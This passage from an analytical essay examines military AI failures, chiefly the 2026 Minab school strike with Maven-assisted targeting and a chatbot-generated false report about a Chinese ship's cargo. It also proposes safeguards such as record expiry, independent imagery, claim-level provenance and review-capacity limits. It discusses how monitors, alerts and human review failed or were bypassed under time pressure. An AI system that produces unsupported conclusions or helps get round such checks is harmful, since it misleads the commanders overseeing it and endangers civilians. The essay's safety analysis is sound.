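A monitor of this kind would not have saved the Tornado, because the error was in how the aircraft was identified. An uncrewed fighter with air-to-air missiles could make a similar error.

The formula would have to include "the target is a friendly aircraft" among the states to avoid, but height, speed and heading are not enough to establish whether the target is friendly. If the monitor could tell reliably, the Air Force would use it instead of the AI to identify targets. Sha's sorting example works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, whereas checking an identification is often about as hard as making one.

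Designers can substitute measurable conditions for the one they care about. A monitor could block any launch that broke limits like those suggested for Patriot, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft and narrow criteria for identifying enemy missiles. These rules are easy to verify and would hold however confused the AI became. But they guarantee only that no missile is launched in the corridor, so a friendly pilot who strays outside it is no longer protected.

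In place of a trustworthy altimeter, the system needs a second source of evidence that fails for different reasons than the first, as NORAD's satellites and radars did. For an uncrewed fighter, a camera image might help check a radar track, as long as the same program doesn't interpret both.

Holding fire would be the obvious equivalent of the pull-up, but during a missile attack it can also cause harm, which leaves the backup with no safe state. This is less of a problem for an uncrewed aircraft than for a Patriot crew under attack, because the aircraft's commander can decide in advance to lose it rather than fire when the identification is in doubt.

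The distinction between being safe now and still being able to recover carries over better than the rest of the mathematics. An aircraft can follow an unidentified target, query it or fly closer to look, and break off after any of these. A missile launch is harder to undo, but it doesn't have to become irreversible at once. If a missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target and needs two seconds to obey an order to abort, the system has 18 seconds to reverse its decision. This helps only if the system keeps looking for evidence that the target's label is wrong. If the Patriot battery had kept checking after launch, the relabelling of the Tornado that the RAF inquiry thought likely might have given it a reason to abort.

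## The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to press reports, the main US targeting database still listed the school as an IRGC facility.

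The label on the school had been wrong for about ten years, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trusted a label only moments old. The school target also passed review by analysts, lawyers and commanders before the launch.

### What officials have confirmed

The US government has confirmed little beyond the existence of an investigation. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cooper has also testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg News. In July President Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, according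 to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* for CNN. Trump also doubted that anyone could produce a conclusive report.

The evidence that the missiles were American is nevertheless strong. Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses public material, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images and videos that a precision strike had damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base beside it. An unnamed US official said in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the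 military had evidence of a strike on the school site almost immediately, but that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

The number of deaths is less certain. Iranian state media reported that 182 people died, 168 of them children. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives this breakdown, and Amnesty International also counted 156 deaths. Bloomberg News counted 123 children among the dead. In the United States, OPB reported at least 165 deaths in March, and Bloomberg Government reported about 180 in May. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the 120 pupils who died, although early reports described a girls' school.

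In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. In September, a fact-finding mission reporting to the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding. Lawyers were still debating the case in November, when *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike violated the laws of war.

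### What the unreleased investigation reportedly found

Bloomberg News was the first to report, in September 2026, that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike partly on heavy reliance on AI, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that more than two dozen current and former officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They described outdated intelligence and images, a shortened schedule and cuts to staff who work to protect civilians. Some Central Command personnel had also expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting program made by the American company Palantir, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

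Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Its reply and the investigators' reported finding can both be true. If Central Command's staff relied on Maven to catch old data, but Palantir had never agreed to provide that check, then nobody was checking for it.

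Many newspapers reported the finding about AI, but most were summarising Bloomberg's article, so their agreement adds little evidence. CNN's reporting in July used its own sources and supports the account of outdated records and reduced staff. The claim about overreliance on Maven depends much more on Bloomberg's sources.

Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A Pentagon official responded that the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates. The elections have passed without any public sign of the report.

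A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing. A fixed calendar deadline would apply even if the investigation were still open.

### How Maven helps to build a target list

The Pentagon has been developing Maven since 2017. The system collects satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents them to planners and commanders. Citing The Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The software can also draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly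 Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

Targeting begins with the military's main database of known sites. The entry for Minab reached Maven labelled "IRGC facility". A site is then proposed as a target (nomination) and given a place in the order of attack (prioritisation). Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that the Minab site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Intelligence analysts, satellite-image specialists, target planners, lawyers, commanders and the crews who would fire the missiles all took part in the later stages.

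Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, and Cooper has said that people make the final decisions on what to strike. These statements describe who has authority but not how much the software shapes the choice. If a program picks 1,000 sites from a much larger database and ranks them, reviewers will spend their time on those 1,000.

Legal review depends on the same data. A military lawyer must judge whether a site is a lawful military target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If the record describes a school as an IRGC facility, a language model can draft a clear, well-organised justification based on that error. A lawyer who reads only the draft and the record behind it has no independent evidence to check them against.

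Armed forces also keep no-strike lists of places such as schools and hospitals. It is unclear whether the Minab school was on the American list. If officials compiled the list from the database that still showed a military site, checking a target against the list would not have helped.

The Czech news channel ČT24 reported that suspicion fell first on the language model Claude and later on Maven. The public evidence does not establish what Claude did with the Minab record or whether it processed the pictures that showed a school. It also does not show that any AI system decided on its own to attack the site.

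### How a ten-year-old error survived

The school was physically separate from the base long before the war. The table compares the changes visible in satellite images with what US records reportedly contained. The dates come from NDTV and from SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

| Year | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base share one compound | Site listed as an IRGC facility |
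| 2016 | A fence and a separate school entrance are visible | No change in the main database |
| 2017–2018 | Walls are complete, and a football pitch and play markings are visible | No change in the main database |
| 2019 | The separation is still visible | Analysts record the changes in a separate system |
| 2026 | The school is open | Main database still lists an IRGC facility |

The 2019 entry matters most, because it means the US government had the correct information for almost seven years. The analysts' system was not connected to the main database, so their notes never reached the people who built the target list. Provenance records alone would not have fixed this. The two systems also needed a link so that a note in one would change the entry in the other, or at least block its use.

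Before the war, analysts tried to refresh old records but could not finish. They began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones until later, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, a summary of CNN's report of 7 July. That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which can move from one day to the next. But the use of a fixed building can also change, and analysts could have checked it weeks before the war because its location would stay the same.

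CNN's sources said that the platform for developing targets also had built-in alerts to recheck old information, and that senior commanders set these alerts aside for "expediency". Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school, and one said the intelligence "was obviously old info".

CNN's account and Bloomberg's suggest different failures. In CNN's account, commanders went ahead despite a warning from the software. Bloomberg's suggests that staff expected Maven to warn them and were reassured when it didn't. Both could have happened if the alert appeared in the database but did not carry over into the list that Maven showed to reviewers. In that case, the age of the record was lost when the record passed from one program to the other, as a classifier's low confidence score can be. If the alert was visible all along, the commanders' decision-making needs correcting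 more than the software does.

The reports about imagery are also hard to reconcile. NDTV cites a June New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. Pictures of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial images already showed the walls and the football pitch. The pictures may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the officials may have been looking for a naval base and paid no attention to the playground. A new picture would solve the first two problems but not the third.

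### Twenty-nine minutes per target

More than 1,000 targets in a day leaves little time for each one. If *R* reviewers are on duty around the clock and *N* targets arrive each day, the working time available per target is

*R* × 1,440 / *N* minutes,

because a day has 1,440 minutes. With an assumed 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets, each target gets 28.8 minutes. Keeping 20 people at their desks day and night would take at least 60 people in three shifts.

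| Rate | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|
| 342 a day | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | Under 6 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds |

The first rate is the average for the campaign, which Kane and Chaudhry put at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They take the 5,000 figure from a book on Project Maven. The last row corresponds to one approval every 3.6 seconds. ČT24 attributes this pace to the Financial Times' account of a series of exercises, in which 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With 2,000 reviewers on duty around the clock, 1,000 targets a day would allow 48 person-hours per target.

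The 29 minutes is an estimate that assumes a 24-hour review, not a record of the time anyone spent on Minab. Berliner Zeitung reports that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within a few days before the war. If they had three days, 20 reviewers could have spent 86 minutes on each target. However, several specialists have to share the time. If an image analyst, a planner and a lawyer each examine every target, 29 minutes leaves each of them less than ten, and six minutes leaves each less than two.

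More time would help only if the reviewers used it to look at new evidence. An analyst with a clear, recent image might notice a football pitch within a minute, but could study the database entry for an hour and find nothing wrong, because the entry was consistent with itself. Several reviewers who consult the same record share a common cause of failure, as NORAD's command posts did when they all received the same false data.

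### The staff who assessed harm to civilians

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme was meant to help planners account for civilians before attacks and to assess harm afterwards. SAN, citing ProPublica, reports that the programme once had about 200 personnel, including roughly 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90 per cent of the programme. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts.

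One person working 24 hours without a break could spend 86 seconds on each of 1,000 targets. Ten people could spend just over 14 minutes on each target. Neither is enough for a thorough investigation, but ten people could have looked for obvious signs of civilian use or concentrated on targets near towns.

Officials told Bloomberg that the cuts were among the causes of the strike. In September, Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that included an article linking the strike to the dismantling of these safeguards. A full team could plausibly have found the school, but no public evidence shows that the old team would have examined this target. The team would also have needed the authority to put a target on hold, since commanders had already proceeded despite warnings about old data.

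### Designs that would have interrupted the failure

An *expiry date* on each record would block the use of old records instead of only warning about them. After a set period the record would become invalid, and Maven would reject it until an analyst had verified the site again, which would make Maven a self-protecting component.

If one per cent of fixed military sites change their use each year, 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will have changed after ten years, and a ten-year-old list of 1,000 sites would contain about 96 outdated descriptions. If no record were more than a year old, the number would be at most ten. Checking 10,000 sites once a year at an hour each would take 10,000 hours, the work of about six full-time analysts. The real figures may differ widely, but regular checks look inexpensive compared with a campaign.

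Commanders could waive an expiry date for the same reason they reportedly set aside the alerts. The system could require a named officer to waive each record separately and state a reason. Waiving a thousand records this way would be slow, and it would show a commander how much of the plan depended on old information. Overworked analysts might also renew records without looking, so each renewal should include the date and source of the image they used.

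*Fresh imagery from an independent source* would have addressed the error directly. Commercial satellite pictures had shown the walls and play markings for years. Ideally, the reviewer should describe the site before seeing its label in the database. A reviewer asked "what is this?" is more likely to answer "a school" than one asked to confirm an IRGC facility. Cloud and limited satellite passes might prevent a new picture on the eve of a war, which is another reason to photograph fixed sites earlier.

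Commanders could also *tie the pace of strikes to the capacity for review*. If each target requires 60 minutes of review and 20 reviewers are always on duty, the limit is 480 targets a day. Reaching 1,000 would need 42 reviewers on duty. The military objection is serious, since an opening attack may lose much of its value if the enemy has a second day to disperse aircraft and missiles. A limit could therefore exempt launchers that threaten people immediately, and delay strikes on buildings that will still be there the next day. It should count hours of review and not just approvals, or reviewers could keep up with a faster pace by spending less time on each target.

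The last safeguard is an *automatic hold near protected sites*. According to Livingstone, the school building was less than 100 yards (91 metres) from the naval installation. A rule that stopped any strike within 100 metres of a known school would have stopped this one, provided that the system took school locations from a source other than the military database, such as public maps, local websites or commercial images.

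A hold would send the target to a person for closer examination rather than ban the strike. A permanent ban would encourage an enemy to put weapons beside schools or add fake schools to public maps. Amnesty International, which called the Minab strike unlawful, also said Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible. In a crowded city, a 100-metre rule might hold a large share of targets, and commanders would then want to shorten the distance. They should choose the distance before a war, when they can count how many schools each option would protect.

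Commanders can also use what they learn from a failed strike to prevent another. According to Cohen, analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the US was responsible. But as of early July the Pentagon had not asked for the usual third stage, a full review of imagery and other intelligence. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, though this information could have helped others who were still planning strikes. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Even if that is right, Central Command could have suspended strikes on every remaining target with an equally old record while the investigation continued.

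### Was it an AI failure?

Officials quoted by The New York Times in March thought the strike probably resulted from a common wartime human error. In a close precedent, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 after the CIA misidentified the building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still had the embassy at its old address. No language model was involved in that bombing. At Minab, too, the wrong label existed years before the war, people failed to correct it, and commanders approved the strike. A military without Maven might have attacked the same naval base on the first day using the same entry.

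The first reason to think AI made the error worse is that it sped up targeting. Berliner Zeitung reports that Maven cut much of the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, and Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. The Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault shortened the schedule, but planners could attempt 1,000 targets in a day partly because software did so much of the preparation. As the target list grew, more old records were in use, while fewer people were checking for civilians.

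Trust in the software may also have weakened the remaining checks. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people can defer too much to language models because the models present fluent recommendations with exact coordinates and a neat order of priority. This is a form of automation bias, which the Patriot crews also faced. Exact coordinates help a missile hit the intended location but don't confirm what is there.

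Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which leading models invented or misstated facts in response to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. That problem is real but probably irrelevant to Minab because, on the public evidence, the software passed on a false record unchanged, as would a model that never invented facts.

The evidence on balance suggests that the strike resulted from an old database error, which AI-supported targeting made easier to miss. Several independent reports and satellite images support the database error. The claim about AI-supported targeting is less secure because it relies largely on anonymous accounts of an unreleased investigation. The full report could settle much of the question by showing which warnings Maven displayed to the people who approved the target, and whether any of them opened a recent picture of the site.

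### Using AI to look for mistakes

The same technology could have identified the school. A program can compare a database entry with current images much faster than a person can, and it does not tire after hundreds of targets. It could also search public sources for a school's name at the coordinates. The Yeshiva World reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

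Such a program could help even if it were far from perfect. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed targets are schools, and that the program flags 90 per cent of the schools but also mistakenly flags five per cent of the other targets. It would flag about 54 targets, of which four or five would be schools. The 20 reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each unflagged target and still have about three hours for each flagged one. Without the program, every target would get 29 minutes.

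The program would still miss one school in ten on average, and about 11 in 12 of its flags would be false, which could lead reviewers to ignore them. Reviewers might also assume that an unflagged site was safe, a mistake some Central Command staff reportedly made with Maven before the strike. Testers could guard against this by adding known schools to practice lists without a flag and measuring how many the reviewers find.

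Such a check also has to lead to a correction at the source. Maven still cannot change the military's authoritative databases by itself, which is a sensible use of least privilege. But if a flag stays inside Maven, another planner who consults the database directly will still see the site listed as an IRGC facility, as planners did after the analysts recorded their remarks in 2019. A flag should suspend the database entry for all users until a named analyst confirms or corrects it.

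## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the operation, officials rechecked the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The chatbot introduced this error itself, whereas the targeting software at Minab passed on a false record that people had left in a database for years.

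### What CNN's sources described

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four unnamed sources said that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Some details came from fewer sources. Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian summary that keeps CNN's source counts, attributes the armed boarding party and the aircraft already in the air to two sources each. A single source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

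Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

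CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. If the chatbot searched secret government material itself, it was probably running on a government network, but the analyst could have pasted the material in instead. Whether the tool was commercial or government-built may not matter much for accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

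The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and no official confirmation or denial is publicly known. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and many other outlets carried the story, but all of them retold CNN's report, as most reports on the Minab investigation retold Bloomberg's. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. Some details also changed in the retelling. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the military nearly attacked the ship, while CNN's sources described a plan to board it.

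### Where the doubts disappeared

The intelligence report itself is not public, so the third column of the table is an inference from the reported sequence.

| Stage | What happened | What later readers could no longer see | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The analyst asked about intelligence on the manifest | The exact wording of the cargo entry | Reading the original |
| Mixing | The chatbot combined open and secret sources | Which fact came from which source | Opening each source |
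| Conclusion | The chatbot identified the cargo | Other things the cargo could have been | Asking a materials specialist |
| Formatting | AI wrote the standard report | That a machine had drawn the conclusion | Review by an editor or supervisor |
| Circulation | The report went round the military | Any doubts the analyst had | Asking the analyst for the evidence |
| Planning | Staff prepared a boarding | How much of the plan depended on one report | Seeking separate confirmation |
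| Recheck | Officials examined the report again | Nothing more; they discovered the use of AI | The recheck itself |

Identifying cargo from a manifest takes several steps. A manifest usually describes goods briefly and in commercial terms, and many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and carbon fibre, have both civilian and nuclear uses. Suppose that the cargo entry has a 70 per cent chance of referring to a certain type of pump. If it does, there is a 70 per cent chance that the pump meets the specification for nuclear work, and if it meets that specification, a 70 per cent chance that the buyer wants it for weapons. The conclusion that the ship carries parts for a weapons programme then has a probability of

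0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34.

Each of the three steps is more likely than not to be true, but the conclusion is probably false. If a chatbot confidently states only the conclusion, the reader cannot see how uncertain the steps are.

Mixing secret intercepts with web sources could have added to the problem. A reader may assume that the intercepts support the report's main claim, even if they show only where the ship was going and the identification of the cargo came from a web page.

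The second use of AI added no evidence, but it made the claim look more reliable. Ynetnews notes that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format. The format used to be weak evidence that someone trained in it had spent time on the content. It no longer is, because a language model can produce it from any text in seconds.

Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily. The point about pressure is convincing, but the one about age is harder to assess because it is older officials' opinion of younger ones. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment linked over-reliance to how much people knew about AI.

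### What the sourcing rules require

The intelligence agencies already had rules against unsupported conclusions. Congress called for analytic standards in 2004, after the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Part of that judgement was also about cargo, aluminium tubes that most agencies thought Iraq had bought for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, and the tubes turned out to be for rockets.

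The main rules are in two directives from the Director of National Intelligence, both in versions from 2015. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. It also assigns ranges to words of probability, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 20 to 45 per cent for "unlikely". In the example of the pumps, each step is "likely" but the conclusion is "unlikely".

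Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analytic reports to identify their sources in notes, describe anything that affects a source's credibility, and, where appropriate, summarise how strong the sources are as a whole. A reader of a report that met both directives should have been able to see what the claim about the ship depended on.

The 2015 texts predate chatbots, but they apply to the finished report, so a machine-written conclusion must meet the same standards as any other. The duty to describe methods can also reasonably be read to include disclosing that a chatbot drew the main conclusion.

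The sourcing directive leaves gaps in practice. An analyst could technically comply by listing every document the chatbot retrieved without having read any of them. The directive covers analysis but not the raw reports that agencies also circulate, and the public accounts do not say which kind the report about the Chinese ship was. Agencies check compliance partly by grading samples of finished reports, which improves later work but does not stop a false report from reaching a commander.

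The Biden administration introduced a more specific rule in October 2024, in a framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security. The rule prohibited agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI outputs without a warning that told readers so. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, and three senators criticised the revocation in September, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. It is unclear whether the rule was still in force when the analyst wrote the report. An analyst who had changed a few sentences could also argue that the report was partly human work and therefore not based "solely" on AI outputs.

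Officials told CNN that there is no single set of standards for verifying AI output, and that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules. The two directives don't contradict this, because they set out what a finished report must contain but not how to check a chatbot's answer.

The number of people who need such guidance is growing fast. In January, Defence Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy to give AI models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel at all levels of classification. In March, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) called that strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance and contrasted it with the NSCAI's *Final Report*. U.S. intelligence agencies had been more cautious when far fewer people used the technology. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported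 that they thought it should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend".

Hegseth has told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI is not making lethal ones. According to ABC 17 News, the law makes commanders responsible for decisions on lethal targets but does not explicitly limit where AI may be used in the steps before them. In the case of the ship, people sent out the false report, planned the boarding and launched the aircraft based on it.

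### Designs that could have stopped the report earlier

*Provenance for each claim* would keep the source attached to every sentence instead of listing all the sources at the end. The report on the ship might then have contained four linked statements:

- The manifest lists a certain item (manifest, with the line number).
- Weapons programmes can use that item (technical handbook, with the page).
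- The buyer has ties to such a programme (intercept, with its date and reliability).
- The ship is therefore carrying components for a weapons programme (inference by a chatbot, not yet reviewed).

The last label matters most. If the software stored it as part of the sentence, it would survive reformatting, and a planner would see that no document contained the central claim. Some readers would lack the clearance to open the intercept, but the label could still show them the type of source and how reliable it was.

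*Marking AI-generated content* is simpler, but a general label will not help for long. When three million people have these tools, most reports may include some AI work, and a planner who sees "prepared with AI" on every page will ignore it. The label needs to show whether AI corrected the spelling or identified the cargo. The drafting software should apply it automatically when the text is created, because detecting machine-written text afterwards is unreliable. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its detector, which in the company's tests had recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged nine per cent of human writing.

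*Automatic claim-checking* compares each statement in a report with the passage it cites. One program splits the report into separate claims, and another assesses whether the cited text supports each one. The drafting tool would then be a self-checking component, because it could hold back a report with unsupported claims.

Such a check works poorly for analysis, because a good analyst's conclusion often goes beyond anything in the sources. A strict checker would flag every judgement, and analysts would soon learn to dismiss the flags. A more workable rule would require a supporting passage for each statement of fact and treat every other sentence as a judgement. A named analyst would have to adopt each judgement, state its probability and give at least one alternative. An analyst who had to write down what else the cargo could be might have opened the manifest again.

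### How well citations and checks work

A citation beside a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, gave extracts from news articles to eight AI search tools and asked them to identify each article, its publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries wrongly, with error rates from 37 to 94 per cent across the tools.

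Specialised tools that search a trusted collection do better, and they are a closer comparison for a system that searches classified files. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which gave false answers, or cited real sources that did not support what they said, in 17 to 33 per cent of cases. The citation errors are especially dangerous in intelligence, because a reader who sees a real document number has little reason to open the document.

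*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that when the language model GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, its sources did not support about 30 per cent of its individual statements. The researchers also built a possible remedy, an automatic checker that agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time.

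As a rough estimate, suppose that a checker correctly judges 88 per cent of both supported and unsupported claims, and that a report makes 20 factual claims, one of them unsupported. The checker will flag on average 2.3 of the 19 supported claims (19 × 0.12), and usually the unsupported one too, so the analyst has about three passages to reread, which might take ten minutes. That seems worthwhile for a report that could send armed personnel onto a foreign ship, although the checker would still miss about one unsupported claim in eight.

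Developers have since replaced the models used in these tests, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the benchmark of invented facts that Kane and Chaudhry cited in 2026 suggests the problem persists. Medical answers and court judgments are also easier to check than a cargo entry in abbreviated trade language, so the 88 per cent figure may not apply to such entries.

A more basic limit is that a claim-checker tests whether the source supports the sentence, not whether the source is true. At Minab it would have approved the statement that the site was an IRGC facility, because the database listed it as one. If the same language model both writes and checks the report, the same misreading of a technical term may also affect both steps, which would be a common-cause failure.

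### Confirmation before forces move

The error reached the armed forces because planners acted on a report that nobody had independently confirmed. Intelligence could adopt an equivalent of NORAD's rule of waiting for a second kind of sensor. Forces would be allowed to prepare on the basis of a single report, but not to board a ship until a separate team had reached the same conclusion from the original sources. That team should work from the manifest and the intercepts, without seeing the chatbot's answer or using the same chatbot.

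Officers have more time to recheck a report about a ship than one about a missile. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots takes about three days to cover 1,000 nautical miles. Officers could have started the recheck when they started planning, without reducing readiness. Confirmation would be harder if the ship were about to enter a port where US forces could not reach it. Commanders would then have to weigh a missed shipment against a confrontation with China, and they would need to know how weak the evidence was.

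A 1993 case shows a less dangerous way to settle such a doubt. The US government said the Chinese ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks while diplomats argued. China finally agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors, who included American experts, found none of the chemicals. The false claim damaged relations and delayed the ship, but nobody boarded it by force.

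The Yinhe incident also shows that analysts can misidentify a ship's cargo without AI. AI lets more people make this mistake, and make it faster. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. If analysts write twice as many reports with the same rate of error, commanders receive twice as many false ones, and the people who recheck reports have half as long for each.

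Chinese analysts drew a similar conclusion about verification. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University on the risks of putting speed before checking. Beijing has an obvious interest in publicising an American mistake, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

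### Did containment work, or was it luck?

One sign that containment worked is that officials found the error before anyone boarded the ship. They examined how the analyst had produced the report, not just its format, and they had the authority to cancel an operation already under way. Preparing the boarding party and launching the aircraft were reversible steps, like starting the bombers' engines in 1980. Hart and Goldwater judged NORAD's system by the same standard when they concluded that it had worked as a whole.

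The recheck can be seen as luck because it came after every earlier opportunity to catch the error had passed, and no common rule for verifying AI output seems to have required it. The accounts of the ship incident don't mention a routine like the one NORAD's officers had in 1980 for comparing a warning with the original data, and they don't explain why officials decided to take a closer look.

That reason would largely settle the question. If a standing rule requires a review of the intelligence before any boarding, the last safeguard worked as designed, though dangerously late. If an officer happened to find the claim odd, the next false report may reach someone less curious. Even a last-minute review that catches nine out of ten such errors has only a 35 per cent chance of catching ten in a row (0.9¹⁰). One of CNN's sources said there had been other AI hallucinations (plausible but false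 outputs) in the intelligence community, although those may never have come close to an operation.

Luck seems the better explanation on the public evidence. Several ordinary checks, such as reading the manifest or asking a specialist, should have stopped the report before it left the analyst's office, but no account mentions any of them.

Inspectors general could find out more. Within two days of CNN's story, senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the records of this case and of Minab. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the senators wanted this access to cover any similar cases not yet public. Their letter relied on press reports, so it does not confirm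 what happened. It also says the Pacific command circulated the false report, whereas CNN reported that this command supplied the intelligence on the manifest. An inquiry would have to establish which command's supervisors should have reviewed the false report.

According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the near-miss in an October letter to President Trump and asked for a White House briefing by 11 November. It is not publicly known whether the briefing took place or whether any inspector general has opened an inquiry. In November, WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) described Warner as the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, a position that may let him press harder. He was then proposing legislation that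 would make companies disclose AI-related risks, but it would not clearly cover an analyst's mistake inside a military command.

If anyone kept the analyst's conversation with the chatbot, it would show whether the chatbot's output described the cargo's identification as uncertain and the rewriting removed that caveat, or whether the output presented the false identification as fact. FedScoop notes that the National Archives expects agencies to keep AI use and its results as records when they rely on them for decisions or official business.

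## AI agents on military and government networks

The chatbot in the Chinese ship case only produced text, and an analyst had to send the report. An *AI agent* can send a report itself. It is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by using tools. It can search a database, send an email, change a record or place an order, and it chooses each step after reading the result of the last. An agent's mistake may therefore alter a system before anyone reads the agent's output.

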